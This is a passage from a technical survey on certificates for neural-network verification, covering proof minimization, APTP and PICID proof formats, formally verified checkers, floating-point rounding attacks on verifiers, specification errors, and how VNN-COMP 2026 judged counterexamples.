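Proofs shrank by between 37% and 82%. Most of the reduction came from the simple backward pass. On ACAS Xu, it removed 80.4% of the vectors by itself, and the best method that uses slack removed only 82.5%.

The minimization methods that produced the smallest proofs didn't always solve the most queries. Within 16 gigabytes and five hours, Marabou proved 82 ACAS Xu queries UNSAT without minimization, 107 with the backward pass, 104 when it also discarded lemmas by contribution, and 96 with the variant. On MaxLeaky, where the proofs shrank least, Marabou solved slightly fewer queries with every form of minimization than without any.

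A minimized proof is also a better starting point for finding out what a verdict depended on, because it leaves out irrelevant lemmas. But it is minimal only for the vectors that the verifier found. A different vector at the same leaf might need fewer or different lemmas, and the search for better vectors remains future work.

### Proofs about a smaller network

Another way to shorten a proof is to shrink the network first. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes merging units whose values have similar ranges and covering the resulting error with an interval. In its example, three hidden units have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and feed the output with weights 1, 1 and −5. Together they always contribute between −0.55 and −0.45, so the verifier can remove all three and add that interval to the output.

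The certificate then needs both an ordinary proof that the smaller network has no violation and a layer-by-layer proof that its output range always includes the original network's output. If the smaller network has a violation that the original lacks, the verifier restores some detail and tries again. To save effort, it writes a proof only after reaching UNSAT.

This is a 2025 design with worked examples, built around Marabou and the MATLAB toolbox CORA. It was published without an implementation or measurements, so the predicted reduction in proof size is still untested.

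### Certificates that list only the cases

All of these proofs come from Marabou's simplex method, which the fastest verifiers don't use. α,β-CROWN, for example, propagates bounds and improves them by gradient ascent, as Ladner and colleagues describe, so it has no simplex equations that would supply Farkas vectors. But it still splits on ReLU units, and *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) uses this to define a format that records only the tree of case splits, called an activation pattern tree proof (APTP).

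An APTP file is plain text. It names the inputs, outputs and ReLU units, states the input range and the output condition that would count as a violation, and then lists the leaves. Their example is a network with four ReLU units and a proof with four leaves:

- v₄ inactive
- v₄ active, v₂ inactive
- v₄, v₂ and v₁ active
- v₄ and v₂ active, v₁ inactive

Together, these leaves cover every activation pattern. The leaf where v₄ is inactive covers eight patterns, because the other three units can each be in either phase.

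The file leaves out the weights, which are already in the network file. It also leaves out multipliers, because verifiers show that a case is impossible in different ways, and a format that required Farkas vectors would exclude most of them. The checker therefore has to work out why each leaf is impossible.

The program that does this, APTPchecker, first confirms that the leaves form a complete tree. For each leaf, it then writes the network, the property and the leaf's phases as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit's input b lies between l and u. If its phase is undecided, it gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and its output f must satisfy

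f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ a·u and f ≤ b − l(1 − a).

These constraints force f = b when a = 1 and f = 0 when a = 0, so they reproduce the ReLU exactly. APTPchecker passes the program to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. If Gurobi finds no solution at any leaf, the certificate is valid.

Checking a leaf this way takes much more work than adding up rows. In proofs from the verifier NeuralSAT, the program for a leaf had an average of 601 units whose phase was still open, so each leaf is a verification problem in its own right. APTPchecker saves time by first looking for units whose phase the input range already determines. After it confirms a leaf, it also tries the leaf's parent, and if the parent is impossible too, it can skip the sibling. The first measure alone raised the number of problems solved by 36%, the second alone by 5%, and the two together by 46%.

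The tests in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* used 400 problems known to be UNSAT, made from 16 image classifiers with 25 properties each. Each property required that small changes to an image leave its classification the same. A problem counted as solved if verification, proof writing and checking all finished within 1,000 seconds. NeuralSAT with APTPchecker solved 363 problems (91%), while Marabou with its own checker solved 70 (18%). On convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, NeuralSAT solved 177 problems and Marabou solved 1.

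Much of that gap reflects the speed of the verifiers rather than the checkers. The slides by Duong and colleagues compare the two checkers more fairly, on 54 problems that Marabou had verified. On easy problems, the checkers took about the same time. The slowest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 with APTPchecker. It is surprising that solving the leaves again could be quicker than checking ready-made multipliers. The reason may be that APTPchecker can skip parts of the tree and work on many leaves in parallel, and that Marabou's proofs contain many unnecessary lemmas.

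The format also worked for α,β-CROWN. Across two configurations of each verifier, APTPchecker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs. The proofs from α,β-CROWN had more leaves than NeuralSAT's (230 on average, against 95) but fewer open units at each leaf (414 against 601), because splitting more often leaves simpler problems for the checker.

APTPchecker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for either of these verifiers. However, the trusted base also includes Gurobi, a large program that uses floating-point arithmetic. A rounding error in Gurobi could cause APTPchecker to certify a false UNSAT result. The paper explicitly assumes that the solver is correct and suggests using several solvers to guard against errors.

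### PICID: learning from proofs, in a standard format

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) returned to detailed proofs and also used them to speed up the search. Its verifier, also called PICID, connects Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL. CaDiCaL selects which phases to try, and Marabou does the arithmetic. Whenever Marabou reaches a contradiction, PICID runs the backward analysis and identifies which case splits the contradiction used. It then records that combination of phases as impossible in a conflict clause, which stops the solver from trying the same combination anywhere else in the tree.

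The toy network from the previous sections shows how this helps. The query was whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and the proof with case splits had three leaves. Suppose a solver of this kind first assumes v₁ active and v₂ inactive. Then f₂ = 0, which contradicts y ≥ 0.25. This contradiction depends only on the assumption about v₂, so the solver learns that v₂ must be active.

The solver then tries v₂ active, which means b₂ ≥ 0. With the auxiliary variable a₁ = f₁ − b₁, which is never negative, the rows combine to −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ − 2a₁, which should be 0 but is at most −2. This contradiction doesn't depend on the assumption about v₁ either, so the solver learns that v₂ must be inactive. The two clauses contradict each other, so the answer is UNSAT. The solver never has to consider v₁ inactive, and the proof has two leaves.

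PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. An Alethe proof is a list of steps, each of which derives a clause from earlier ones by a named rule, and the last step derives the empty clause, which is a contradiction. Alethe has a rule for Farkas' lemma, but it requires a multiplier for every bound as well as every equation. PICID therefore computes the multipliers for the bounds from the weighted sum of the equations, using exact arithmetic.

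A standard format is useful because an independent checker for it already exists. Carcara, which other researchers wrote for SMT proofs in general, uses exact arithmetic and is much smaller than PICID. Nobody has formally verified Carcara itself.

Before PICID writes a Farkas vector into the proof, it tests whether the vector works. If the test fails, PICID writes a "hole", a step that states a clause without proving it. The checker can still confirm everything else, so a proof with holes shows that the verdict is right if the unproved clauses are true.

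Isac and colleagues tested PICID on four benchmarks from VNN-COMP. The networks had between 64 and 1,024 units, and the time limit was 30 or 90 minutes depending on the benchmark. The table shows what became of each UNSAT answer:

| Benchmark | Verifier | UNSAT answers | Proof valid | Proof has holes | Proof invalid | Check ran out of time or memory | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Marabou with Alethe | 82 | 82 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
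| | PICID | 95 | 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | PICID, 16 cores | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| | NeuralSAT | 135 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 55 |
| CERSYVE | Marabou with Alethe | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | PICID | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | PICID, 16 cores | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeNLP | Marabou with Alethe | 202 | 156 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| | PICID | 246 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| | PICID, 16 cores | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
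| MNIST_FC (handwritten digits) | Marabou with Alethe | 165 | 157 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| | PICID | 209 | 201 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| | PICID, 16 cores | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Clause learning clearly helped. On UNSAT queries that every method solved, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou with Alethe proofs, and 4 to 10.2 times as fast with 16 cores. The results on SAT queries were mixed, and on one benchmark PICID without parallel processing was slower than Marabou. Writing proofs added more time than in 2022. Compared with Marabou's own proof format, Alethe alone increased the time for UNSAT queries by 18% to 60%. The general-purpose approach still did not work, since cvc5 solved no ACAS Xu queries within two hours.

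Isac and colleagues report valid proofs in more than 99% of cases, but this counts only the cases where PICID wrote a proof. Without parallel processing, PICID gave 558 UNSAT answers and wrote proofs for 504 of them, of which 500 were valid. It wrote no proof for the other 54 because Marabou's initial simplification had already settled the query. For someone who won't accept an UNSAT answer without a certificate, the success rate is therefore 500 out of 558, or about 90%.

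### A false UNSAT on a CERSYVE network

The most informative failures came from CERSYVE, the smallest of the four benchmarks. Its networks are used as control certificates, so a false UNSAT result could lead an engineer to believe that an unsafe controller is safe.

On one query, Marabou returned SAT and PICID returned UNSAT. A violation existed, so PICID was wrong. However, its proof had holes where PICID had ruled out certain combinations of phases, found that the Farkas vectors for them didn't work, and marked those steps as unproved. Isac and colleagues conclude that the holes correspond to the parts of the search that PICID may have solved incorrectly, possibly because of numerical instability.

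Every input that violates the property lies in one of the regions marked by the holes, assuming that the initial simplification, which happens before the proof starts, was correct. Carcara had confirmed every step except the holes. If all the unproved clauses were true of a violating input, the confirmed steps would derive a contradiction from true statements, which is impossible. At least one of those clauses must therefore be false of the input, which means that the input has exactly the combination of phases that the clause rules out. An engineer who had only PICID's proof could have searched only the marked regions.

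This is probably the clearest example so far of a record that locates a verifier's own error. The holes show where the error is, as a list of active and inactive units, but they don't explain what went wrong in the arithmetic. A hole also doesn't prove that the verdict is false. The 77 bad leaves in the 2022 experiments were the same kind of failure, and cvc5 found every case to be impossible. In both situations, the natural next step is to check the holes with an exact solver. On the CERSYVE query, the solver would have found a violation in at least one of them.

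PICID returned UNSAT for two other CERSYVE queries, but Carcara rejected the proofs, which had passed PICID's own tests. Marabou hadn't solved either query, so there was no second answer to compare. The proofs are faulty, but the UNSAT verdicts could still be correct.

### Detailed proofs against compact ones

The ACAS Xu results also allow a direct comparison between the two kinds of certificate. These are the average times for UNSAT queries that every method solved:

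| Verifier | Verification | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou with Alethe | 522 s | 395 s |
| PICID | 226 s | 114 s |
| PICID, 16 cores | 128 s | 288 s |
| NeuralSAT | 49 s | 731 s |

NeuralSAT was by far the quickest to reach a verdict, but its proofs took 15 times as long to check as to find, whereas PICID's took half as long to check as to find. Finding and independent checking together took less than half as long with PICID as with NeuralSAT. Running PICID on 16 cores made checking slower, perhaps because each part of the search proved its own lemmas, which left duplicates in the combined proof.

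These results do not show that detailed proofs are better in general. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* left ACAS Xu out of its tests because verifiers can solve those queries without splitting on units, and a format that records only such splits may be a poor fit. On its own benchmark of larger image networks, compact proofs did much better. For technical reasons, Isac and colleagues could generate NeuralSAT proofs for only one of their four benchmarks. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on a benchmark that suits both.

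The larger obstacle is that detailed proofs exclude the techniques that make the best verifiers fast. PICID doesn't use the symbolic bounding methods of NeuralSAT or α,β-CROWN, because their steps are hard to prove, so it can't handle networks as large as those verifiers can. Compact proofs avoid this problem by not recording those steps.

They also have an advantage when the verdict is false. APTPchecker encodes the network exactly, so if Gurobi finds a solution at some leaf, that solution is a violating input, apart from rounding. A failed check could therefore produce a counterexample as well as the location of the failure. The published algorithm only returns "uncertified", but a small change would let it save the solution too.

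A possible compromise is to keep the multipliers but make them sparse and exact. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates that are made of fractions and that any solver could write. It proves that a contradiction among linear constraints in d dimensions never needs more than d + 1 non-zero multipliers. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check a Farkas vector grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero entries in the constraints and the length of the fractions. It supports this with a worked example and makes no claims about speed, so it is an open question whether the fractions stay short enough on real networks.

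All of this work uses networks that are small by current standards. The largest in the APTP benchmark has 1.7 million parameters. The checker failed on 14 of the 200 problems for networks of that type. Each network had 25 problems, so the checker must have confirmed at least 11 proofs for the largest one. Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open-weight language model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, nearly 600,000 times as many as that network. Language models also multiply computed values by one another, which neither PICID nor APTPchecker supports.

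## Formally verified checkers and the gap between proof and deployed network

Proof checkers such as Carcara are ordinary programs, so a single bug could make one accept an invalid certificate. Marabou's own checker, written in C++, also rounds its arithmetic.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show how small such a mistake can be. They examined a published program by Leino and colleagues that certifies a classifier's output as robust, meaning that no input change up to a stated size ε would alter the classification. The program divides a vector by its length, first adding one billionth to the length to avoid dividing by zero. If the network's weights are small enough, the added billionth is larger than the length, and the program underestimates how sensitive the network is.

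To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary handwritten-digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. These changes cancel out, so the network behaves as before. Leino's program reported that the network classified 98.42% of 10,000 test images both correctly and robustly. For 8,682 of the certified images, Tobler and colleagues found a change within the limit that altered the classification. They also found that the program certified any output whose scores were all equal, for any ε, even though a tiny change can break a tie and alter the result.

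Ordinary testing could easily miss both bugs because they appear only with unusual weights or inputs. The alternative is to prove the program correct in a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a formal proof.

### The Imandra checker

Desmartin and colleagues built a formally verified checker for Marabou's proof trees. It runs in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the theorem is about the same code that runs. Imandra calculates with unlimited precision, so the checker has no rounding errors.

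At each leaf, the checker rewrites the constraints as linear polynomials. Each row of the matrix A becomes an equation p(x) = 0. An upper bound u on a variable x becomes u − x ≥ 0, and a lower bound l becomes x − l ≥ 0. A certificate multiplies the equations by any numbers and the inequalities by non-negative numbers, then adds everything up. It is valid if all the variables cancel and leave a negative constant. For the leaf of the toy network where both units are active, the calculation is:

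| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Rows, combined by the Farkas vector | −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ |
| x₁ ≥ 2, taken twice | 2(x₁ − 2) |
| x₂ ≤ 1, taken twice | 2(1 − x₂) |
| b₂ ≥ 0, taken once | b₂ |
| Total | −2 |

The formal proof that a negative total rules out any solution is nearly 200 lines long, with its supporting lemmas.

For splits, Desmartin and colleagues had to prove that every solution of the parent problem satisfies at least one of the two cases, which was harder than the proof for leaves. The soundness theorem then follows by induction on the tree. For a proof tree T and a list C of ReLU constraints:

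If check_tree(A, u, l, C, T) = true, then no s satisfies As = 0, l ≤ s ≤ u and every constraint in C.

In words, whenever the checker accepts a tree, the query really has no solution. A program that rejected every certificate would also satisfy this theorem, so only experiments can show that the checker is useful. Desmartin and colleagues tested it on 276 proofs about a network that predicts vehicle collisions (137 ReLU units) and 180 about a robot controller (32 units). They left out 50 proofs that were too large, with a limit of 5 megabytes. Both the Imandra checker and Marabou's C++ checker accepted every proof. The average times were:

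| Benchmark | Verification | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot controller | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Checking in Imandra took about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as verification and C++ checking together. It was roughly 900 times slower than the C++ checker alone on one benchmark and 8,000 times slower on the other. Desmartin and colleagues suspect the main causes are exact arithmetic and simple lists, which are convenient for proofs but slow to search. Faster data structures might help a lot.

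More seriously, the theorem doesn't cover the lemmas that use a ReLU to tighten bounds. The checker has code for these lemmas, but nobody has proved that code sound, and Desmartin and colleagues turned the lemmas off in Marabou for their tests. They describe the lemmas as key to handling larger queries. The checker also can't handle smooth activation functions, because Marabou doesn't produce proofs for the approximations they require.

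*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) presents a certificate format that could help with bound tightening. It includes certificates that one linear inequality follows from others, as well as certificates of contradiction. Suppose x ≥ 0 and a unit's input is s = −2x − 1/5. Adding 2 times (−x ≤ 0) to (s + 2x ≤ −1/5) gives s ≤ −1/5, so the unit is always inactive. The certificate is the pair of multipliers (2, 1), which a checker can confirm with exact fractions. The paper gives worked examples of this kind but no benchmark, and its soundness proofs are pen-and-paper proofs.

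Given the Imandra theorem, a user no longer has to trust Marabou or the logic of the checker. The user still has to trust Imandra itself, the code that reads Marabou's files, and the computer, and to assume that A, u, l and C correctly describe the network and the property. Desmartin and colleagues leave proving that assumption to future work. When the checker rejects a proof, it can identify which parts of the tree failed. These correspond to the points in the search where Marabou didn't produce a correct proof.

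### Proving the method correct

Another approach is to prove the verification method itself correct, so individual results need no certificates. This is realistic only if the method is simple. Tobler and colleagues chose a method based on Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a function can change, and wrote it in Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier.

For each pair of classes i and j, their program computes a number Lᵢⱼ such that moving the input by a distance d changes the difference between the two scores by at most d × Lᵢⱼ. If class j has the highest score, the output is robust when

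yⱼ − yᵢ > ε × Lᵢⱼ for every other class i.

The bound L is the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. ReLU doesn't increase the bound, because it never moves two numbers further apart. Suppose two hidden layers can stretch a vector by factors of at most 2 and 3, and the final layer's weights for the two classes differ by a vector of length 0.5. Then L is 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3, and for ε = 0.3, the winning score has to be ahead by more than 0.9.

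The program computes the L values once per network. Certifying an output then takes only a few comparisons and about 8 milliseconds, including reading and printing, regardless of the network's size.

The difficult part is calculating how much a layer can stretch a vector. The usual algorithm, the power method, approaches the answer from below, so stopping early gives a number that is too small and therefore unsafe. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. It repeatedly replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, then takes a root of the final matrix's norm. To keep the numbers manageable, the program cuts them off after 16 decimal places, but it bounds the error this causes and adds that bound back.

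Dafny confirms that if the program certifies an output, no input within distance ε of the original gives a different classification. The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It applies to fully connected ReLU networks without the constants that units usually add to their sums, though Tobler and colleagues say that including these would be straightforward. They tested the program on three image classifiers:

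| Dataset | Accuracy | ε | Time to compute bounds | Outputs certified | Certified by Leino's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.4% | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.74% | 95.76% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 89.1% | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 83.65% | 83.70% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 57.7% | 0.141 | 19 hours | 46.12% | 46.42% |

The proof therefore loses very few certified outputs, but the networks had to be trained specially to have small Lipschitz bounds. Such networks are about 30 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the most advanced robust models. A refusal means only that some class was too close to the winner for this bound. It comes with no counterexample, so the output may still be robust.

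Robustness is a hyperproperty, a property of several runs taken together, because it compares the network's behaviour on two inputs. Another example is a rule that raising an applicant's income must never lower their credit score. *The Rocq-NN-Roll Prover*, a 2026 paper by Aleksandrov, Jackisch and Völlinger, is about proving such properties in the proof assistant Rocq. It is listed among the accepted papers of CAV, a leading verification conference. Aleksandrov and Völlinger had earlier formalised piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, in Rocq. Any theorem in Rocq rests on Rocq's small proof-checking core and on the definitions and axioms that the theorem uses, including the definition of the network.

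### TorchLean and the choice of arithmetic

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) aim at a wider range of networks in *TORCHLEAN*. Their library, TorchLean, lets people write networks in the proof assistant Lean much as they would in PyTorch, the machine-learning framework. It translates a supported network into a graph of basic operations with precise mathematical definitions. Running, training and verification all use this graph, so there is no separate exported copy that might differ from the original.

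George and colleagues proved that interval bound propagation is sound on these graphs and that the gradient calculation used in training is correct for supported operations. Other programs can supply tighter bounds, but these count as verified only after Lean has checked them against the graph. The library includes runnable language models and image generators, though the verification proofs cover a much smaller part of it.

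TorchLean's verification results are modest. On 30 robustness queries about a digit classifier, interval bounds proved none and TorchLean's more refined bounds proved 6. An external program produced bounds that would prove 13, but those still needed to pass Lean's check. Even the 6 proofs depend on an assumption about rounding, because the checks ran in Lean's fast floating-point arithmetic, whose inner workings can't be reasoned about in Lean's logic.

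TorchLean can avoid that assumption by using its own definition of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which specifies every operation down to the bit. George and colleagues proved that, barring overflow and invalid values, each basic operation in this definition gives the exact result rounded to the nearest representable number. But in one test, a stage of refining a neural controller took 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's definition, some 80,000 times as long as the roughly 0.015 seconds it took in PyTorch.

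### When rounding breaks a true theorem

The theorems about the Imandra checker and the Dafny certifier apply to the network as a function of real numbers. These programs use exact arithmetic, which rules out mistakes in the checking, but the deployed network still rounds after almost every operation. A 32-bit floating-point number is stored as a sign, an exponent and 23 binary digits. Even 0.1 has no exact representation in this format (Tsao and Talbot, 2026, *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*).

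A property proved for real numbers can fail in a computer's 32-bit arithmetic. Let y = (16,777,216 + x) − 16,777,216, and let the property require y to be at least 0.5 whenever x is between 0.5 and 1. With real numbers, y equals x, so the property is true and has a very short proof. But the next 32-bit floating-point number above 16,777,216 (2²⁴) is 16,777,218, so the computer rounds 16,777,216 + x down to 16,777,216, and y comes out as 0. The property fails on every allowed input, although the proof contains no mistake. Doing the subtraction before adding x would give the right answer, so the result depends on the order of operations, which varies between software libraries and processors.

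Real networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit them anyway. Their target was MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory but ignores how the deployed network rounds. The attack has three steps:

1. Take an image that the verifier calls robust and darken it until the verifier only just certifies it. A further change in brightness of less than one ten-millionth would make certification fail.
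2. Use the verifier to find the permitted variation of this image that comes closest to a different classification. In real arithmetic, the correct class still wins by a minute margin.
3. Make random changes of about 0.0000002 to patches of pixels, keeping those that reduce the margin, until rounding errors push it below zero.

The result is an image that the network misclassifies, inside a region certified by the verifier to contain no such image. Jia and Rinard found examples for each of five ways of running the same network in PyTorch on CPUs and GPUs. They also proved that suitable starting points exist for essentially any classifier. As an input moves continuously from a robust image to one in another class, the worst-case margin goes from positive to negative, so at some point it is positive but as small as the attacker likes.

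One weakness of this demonstration is that it depends on artificially darkened images. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) notes that the misclassified images lie outside the certified region of the original photographs, and reports a separate attack that works on unaltered test images, inside their certified regions. An engineer worried about accidents may tolerate an error that occurs only when the margin is almost zero, but the error is much harder to accept when an adversary can choose the inputs. Jia and Rinard show that fooling a verifier becomes easier still if the adversary can also supply the network, and they argue that adjusting the verifier's tolerances can't fix the problem.

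One remedy is to verify the network under the exact rules of floating-point arithmetic, as TorchLean's bit-level definition allows. General-purpose solvers can do this in principle, but according to Jia and Rinard, the ones used for neural networks did not, because it was too slow.

Sound rounding takes less computation. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the range includes every value the computer might produce. In the example above, 16,777,216 + x ranges from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218, and y ranges from 0 to 2. The range for y includes values below 0.5, so the verifier correctly leaves the property uncertified. Some certification programs already rounded this way by 2020 for straightforward sums of products. Faster ways of computing the same layer may round differently and need their own analysis. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point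 Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for the kind of bounds that the Dafny certifier uses.

Networks that use only integers avoid floating-point errors. The verifier has to analyse the integer version, because a guarantee for the original network may not hold after conversion to integers.

None of these remedies helps if the deployed program performs different operations from those in the model. Verified compilation would close that gap by proving that the machine code computes what the model specifies. TorchLean does not provide such a proof. Its code for graphics cards is outside Lean's logic, and George and colleagues state as an assumption that this code agrees with the model. They can test the assumption but have not proved it. They see verified versions of the most important operations as a possible later step.

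### From the engineers' rule to the solver's query

A verifier receives a file of numerical constraints, which someone has to derive from a rule about aircraft or patients. Mistakes at this stage can leave a proof perfectly valid. Property 3 of ACAS Xu, for example, covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away. Suppose an engineer swapped the two limits by accident, so that the query required the distance x to be at least 1,800 and at most 1,500. No input satisfies both conditions, so no violation exists and UNSAT is the right answer. The certificate is one line long:

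(1,500 − x) + (x − 1,800) = −300.

This is a genuine contradiction, by the lemma that Desmartin and colleagues proved. It would hold for any network, including one that always steered towards the intruder.

Less obvious errors can come from units, the scaling usually applied to a network's inputs, or the conversion of the network itself. George and colleagues give the example of a certificate for a network with the wrong padding (the values a program adds around the edge of an image). The certificate is valid, but it applies to a different calculation from the one the engineers intended.

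Better query languages can prevent some of these errors. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard query format a precise grammar, a type system and a mathematical definition of what each query means, formalised in the proof assistant Agda. This should stop two verifiers from interpreting the same file differently, but it can't reveal that an engineer typed the wrong distance.

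Vehicle, a specification language, works at a higher level. Engineers write a property once, and Vehicle translates it into queries for a verifier and statements for a proof assistant, where they can use the property to prove something about the whole machine. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) explains how this works in Rocq. The network is represented as a function with known input and output sizes but no visible weights, and the verified property as an axiom. Rocq checks the reasoning that follows from the axiom, but the axiom itself depends on the verifier, such as Marabou, so a false UNSAT would pass into the machine's safety proof. Checked certificates could remove this weakness, and Desmartin and colleagues hope to extend their theorem to specifications written in Vehicle.

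Even a complete chain of proofs, from the specification to the machine code, would show only that the verdict follows from the specification. People who know the system must still judge whether the specification is right. The counterexamples to property 2 of ACAS Xu at least gave them a reason to re-examine the rule. An UNSAT verdict on a badly written query gives them no such reason, and a valid certificate may even make engineers less likely to check the query.

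## Counterexamples as records of a violated property

A counterexample is a much shorter record than a proof of safety. For ACAS Xu, the proof trees that Isac and colleagues collected in 2022 had about 13,000 leaves per query, whereas a counterexample is five numbers. Confirming it takes one run of the network, which requires little computation even for an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs.

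A counterexample is the most common record of a failed check and the easiest to trust. But people can still disagree about whether a borderline counterexample is valid, and even an undisputed one does not explain why the network produced that output.

### How VNN-COMP 2026 judged violations

The yearly competition for verifiers has to settle many such disagreements. In 2026, it had thirteen tools and 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer, SAT or UNSAT, earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout earned nothing. One mistake therefore cancels fifteen correct answers, and a tool gains from guessing only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark (a set of related instances) got 100.

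The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. Ladner and colleagues explain that when tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation (SAT) is counted as correct only if it supplies a valid counterexample. Such a counterexample refutes an UNSAT answer, but a tool that answers UNSAT supplies no evidence and has no way under the rules to refute a SAT answer. This seems lopsided, but it is hard to see an alternative without proof certificates.

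The VNN-COMP organisers validate a counterexample using only its input. They discard the output values in the tool's file because some tools omitted them or listed values that didn't match the network's recalculated output. They recalculate the output with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, so validity depends on how that program rounds on the machine they use. In 2025, some inputs violated the property on one kind of hardware but not on another, as Wu (2025) told participants on the organisers' behalf in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*.

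Kaulen and colleagues responded by scoring the same answers twice, once with no tolerance and once allowing discrepancies of up to one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of penalised answers in the main track rose from 62 to 495. All 433 extra penalties were for UNSAT answers, and 382 of them went to SobolBox, a tool that searches sample points for violations and answers UNSAT if it finds none. Only the fifth and sixth places changed in the final ranking.

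### How a tolerance can make both answers correct

Suppose a network computes y = 2x for x between 0 and 1, and any y of at least 2.00005 is a violation. The largest possible output is 2, so the right answer is UNSAT. If the organisers allow errors of up to 0.0001 in every constraint, a tool could instead answer SAT and submit x = 1. The output, 2, is 0.00005 short of a violation, which is within the tolerance, so the organisers would accept this answer as well.

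The tool could also submit x = 1.0001, which exceeds the permitted range by no more than the tolerance. The network then outputs 2.0002, which clearly violates the property. Allowing input errors is the more dangerous of the two concessions because a network can magnify them. If the network computed y = 1,000x, the same excess of 0.0001 would add 0.1 to the output.

Because of the tolerance, one tool has answered the original query and the other has answered a looser one. If the organisers then treat the accepted counterexample as proof of a violation, the tool with the right answer loses 150 points.

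For 2026, the organisers stopped forgiving errors in the input. They also fixed the version of ONNX Runtime and ran it on ordinary processors, and they sorted counterexamples by output:

| Input | Output, as recalculated | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the range | Breaks the property exactly | Correct, and proves UNSAT answers wrong |
| Inside the range | Breaks it only if errors up to 0.0001 are forgiven | Full points, but no effect on UNSAT answers |
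| Inside the range | Doesn't break it, even with the tolerance | Incorrect |
| Outside the range | Any | Incorrect |

In the example, x = 1.0001 would now fail, while x = 1 would fall in the middle category. Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but a counterexample that is valid only within the tolerance no longer counts against a tool that answered UNSAT. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The reference run also involves rounding, so its result may differ from both the exact mathematics and the deployed program. Specifying which software to use makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but not necessarily correct in those other settings.

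If the record also included the margin by which the output breaks the rule, and the software and hardware the tool used, a reader could see at once whether rounding might matter. Kaulen and colleagues suggest a stronger measure, searching for counterexamples that hold on every platform.

### Wrong answers and UNSAT answers without proofs

α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. These are the results for some of the tools:

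| Tool | Score | SAT answers credited | UNSAT answers credited | Answers penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 759 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The tools have improved a great deal since Reluplex. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, 47 of them SAT, within the limit of 116 seconds each. These included property 7, on which Reluplex timed out in 2017. The new version of the query format also allows rules that compare two runs of a network, for example that a larger input must give a larger output. A counterexample to such a rule is a pair of inputs. Four tools found one for each of 50 new queries of this kind about ACAS Xu.

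Across all tools, the organisers penalised 1,135 answers, a total that combines wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate, an early prototype, accounts for 955 of them. Its developer, David Shriver, blames a last-minute bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples. This is consistent with the ACAS Xu results, where other tools found violations on 47 instances and Agate got 46 penalties and no credit for any SAT answer. Agate's verdicts were probably right but counted as wrong because they lacked valid counterexamples.

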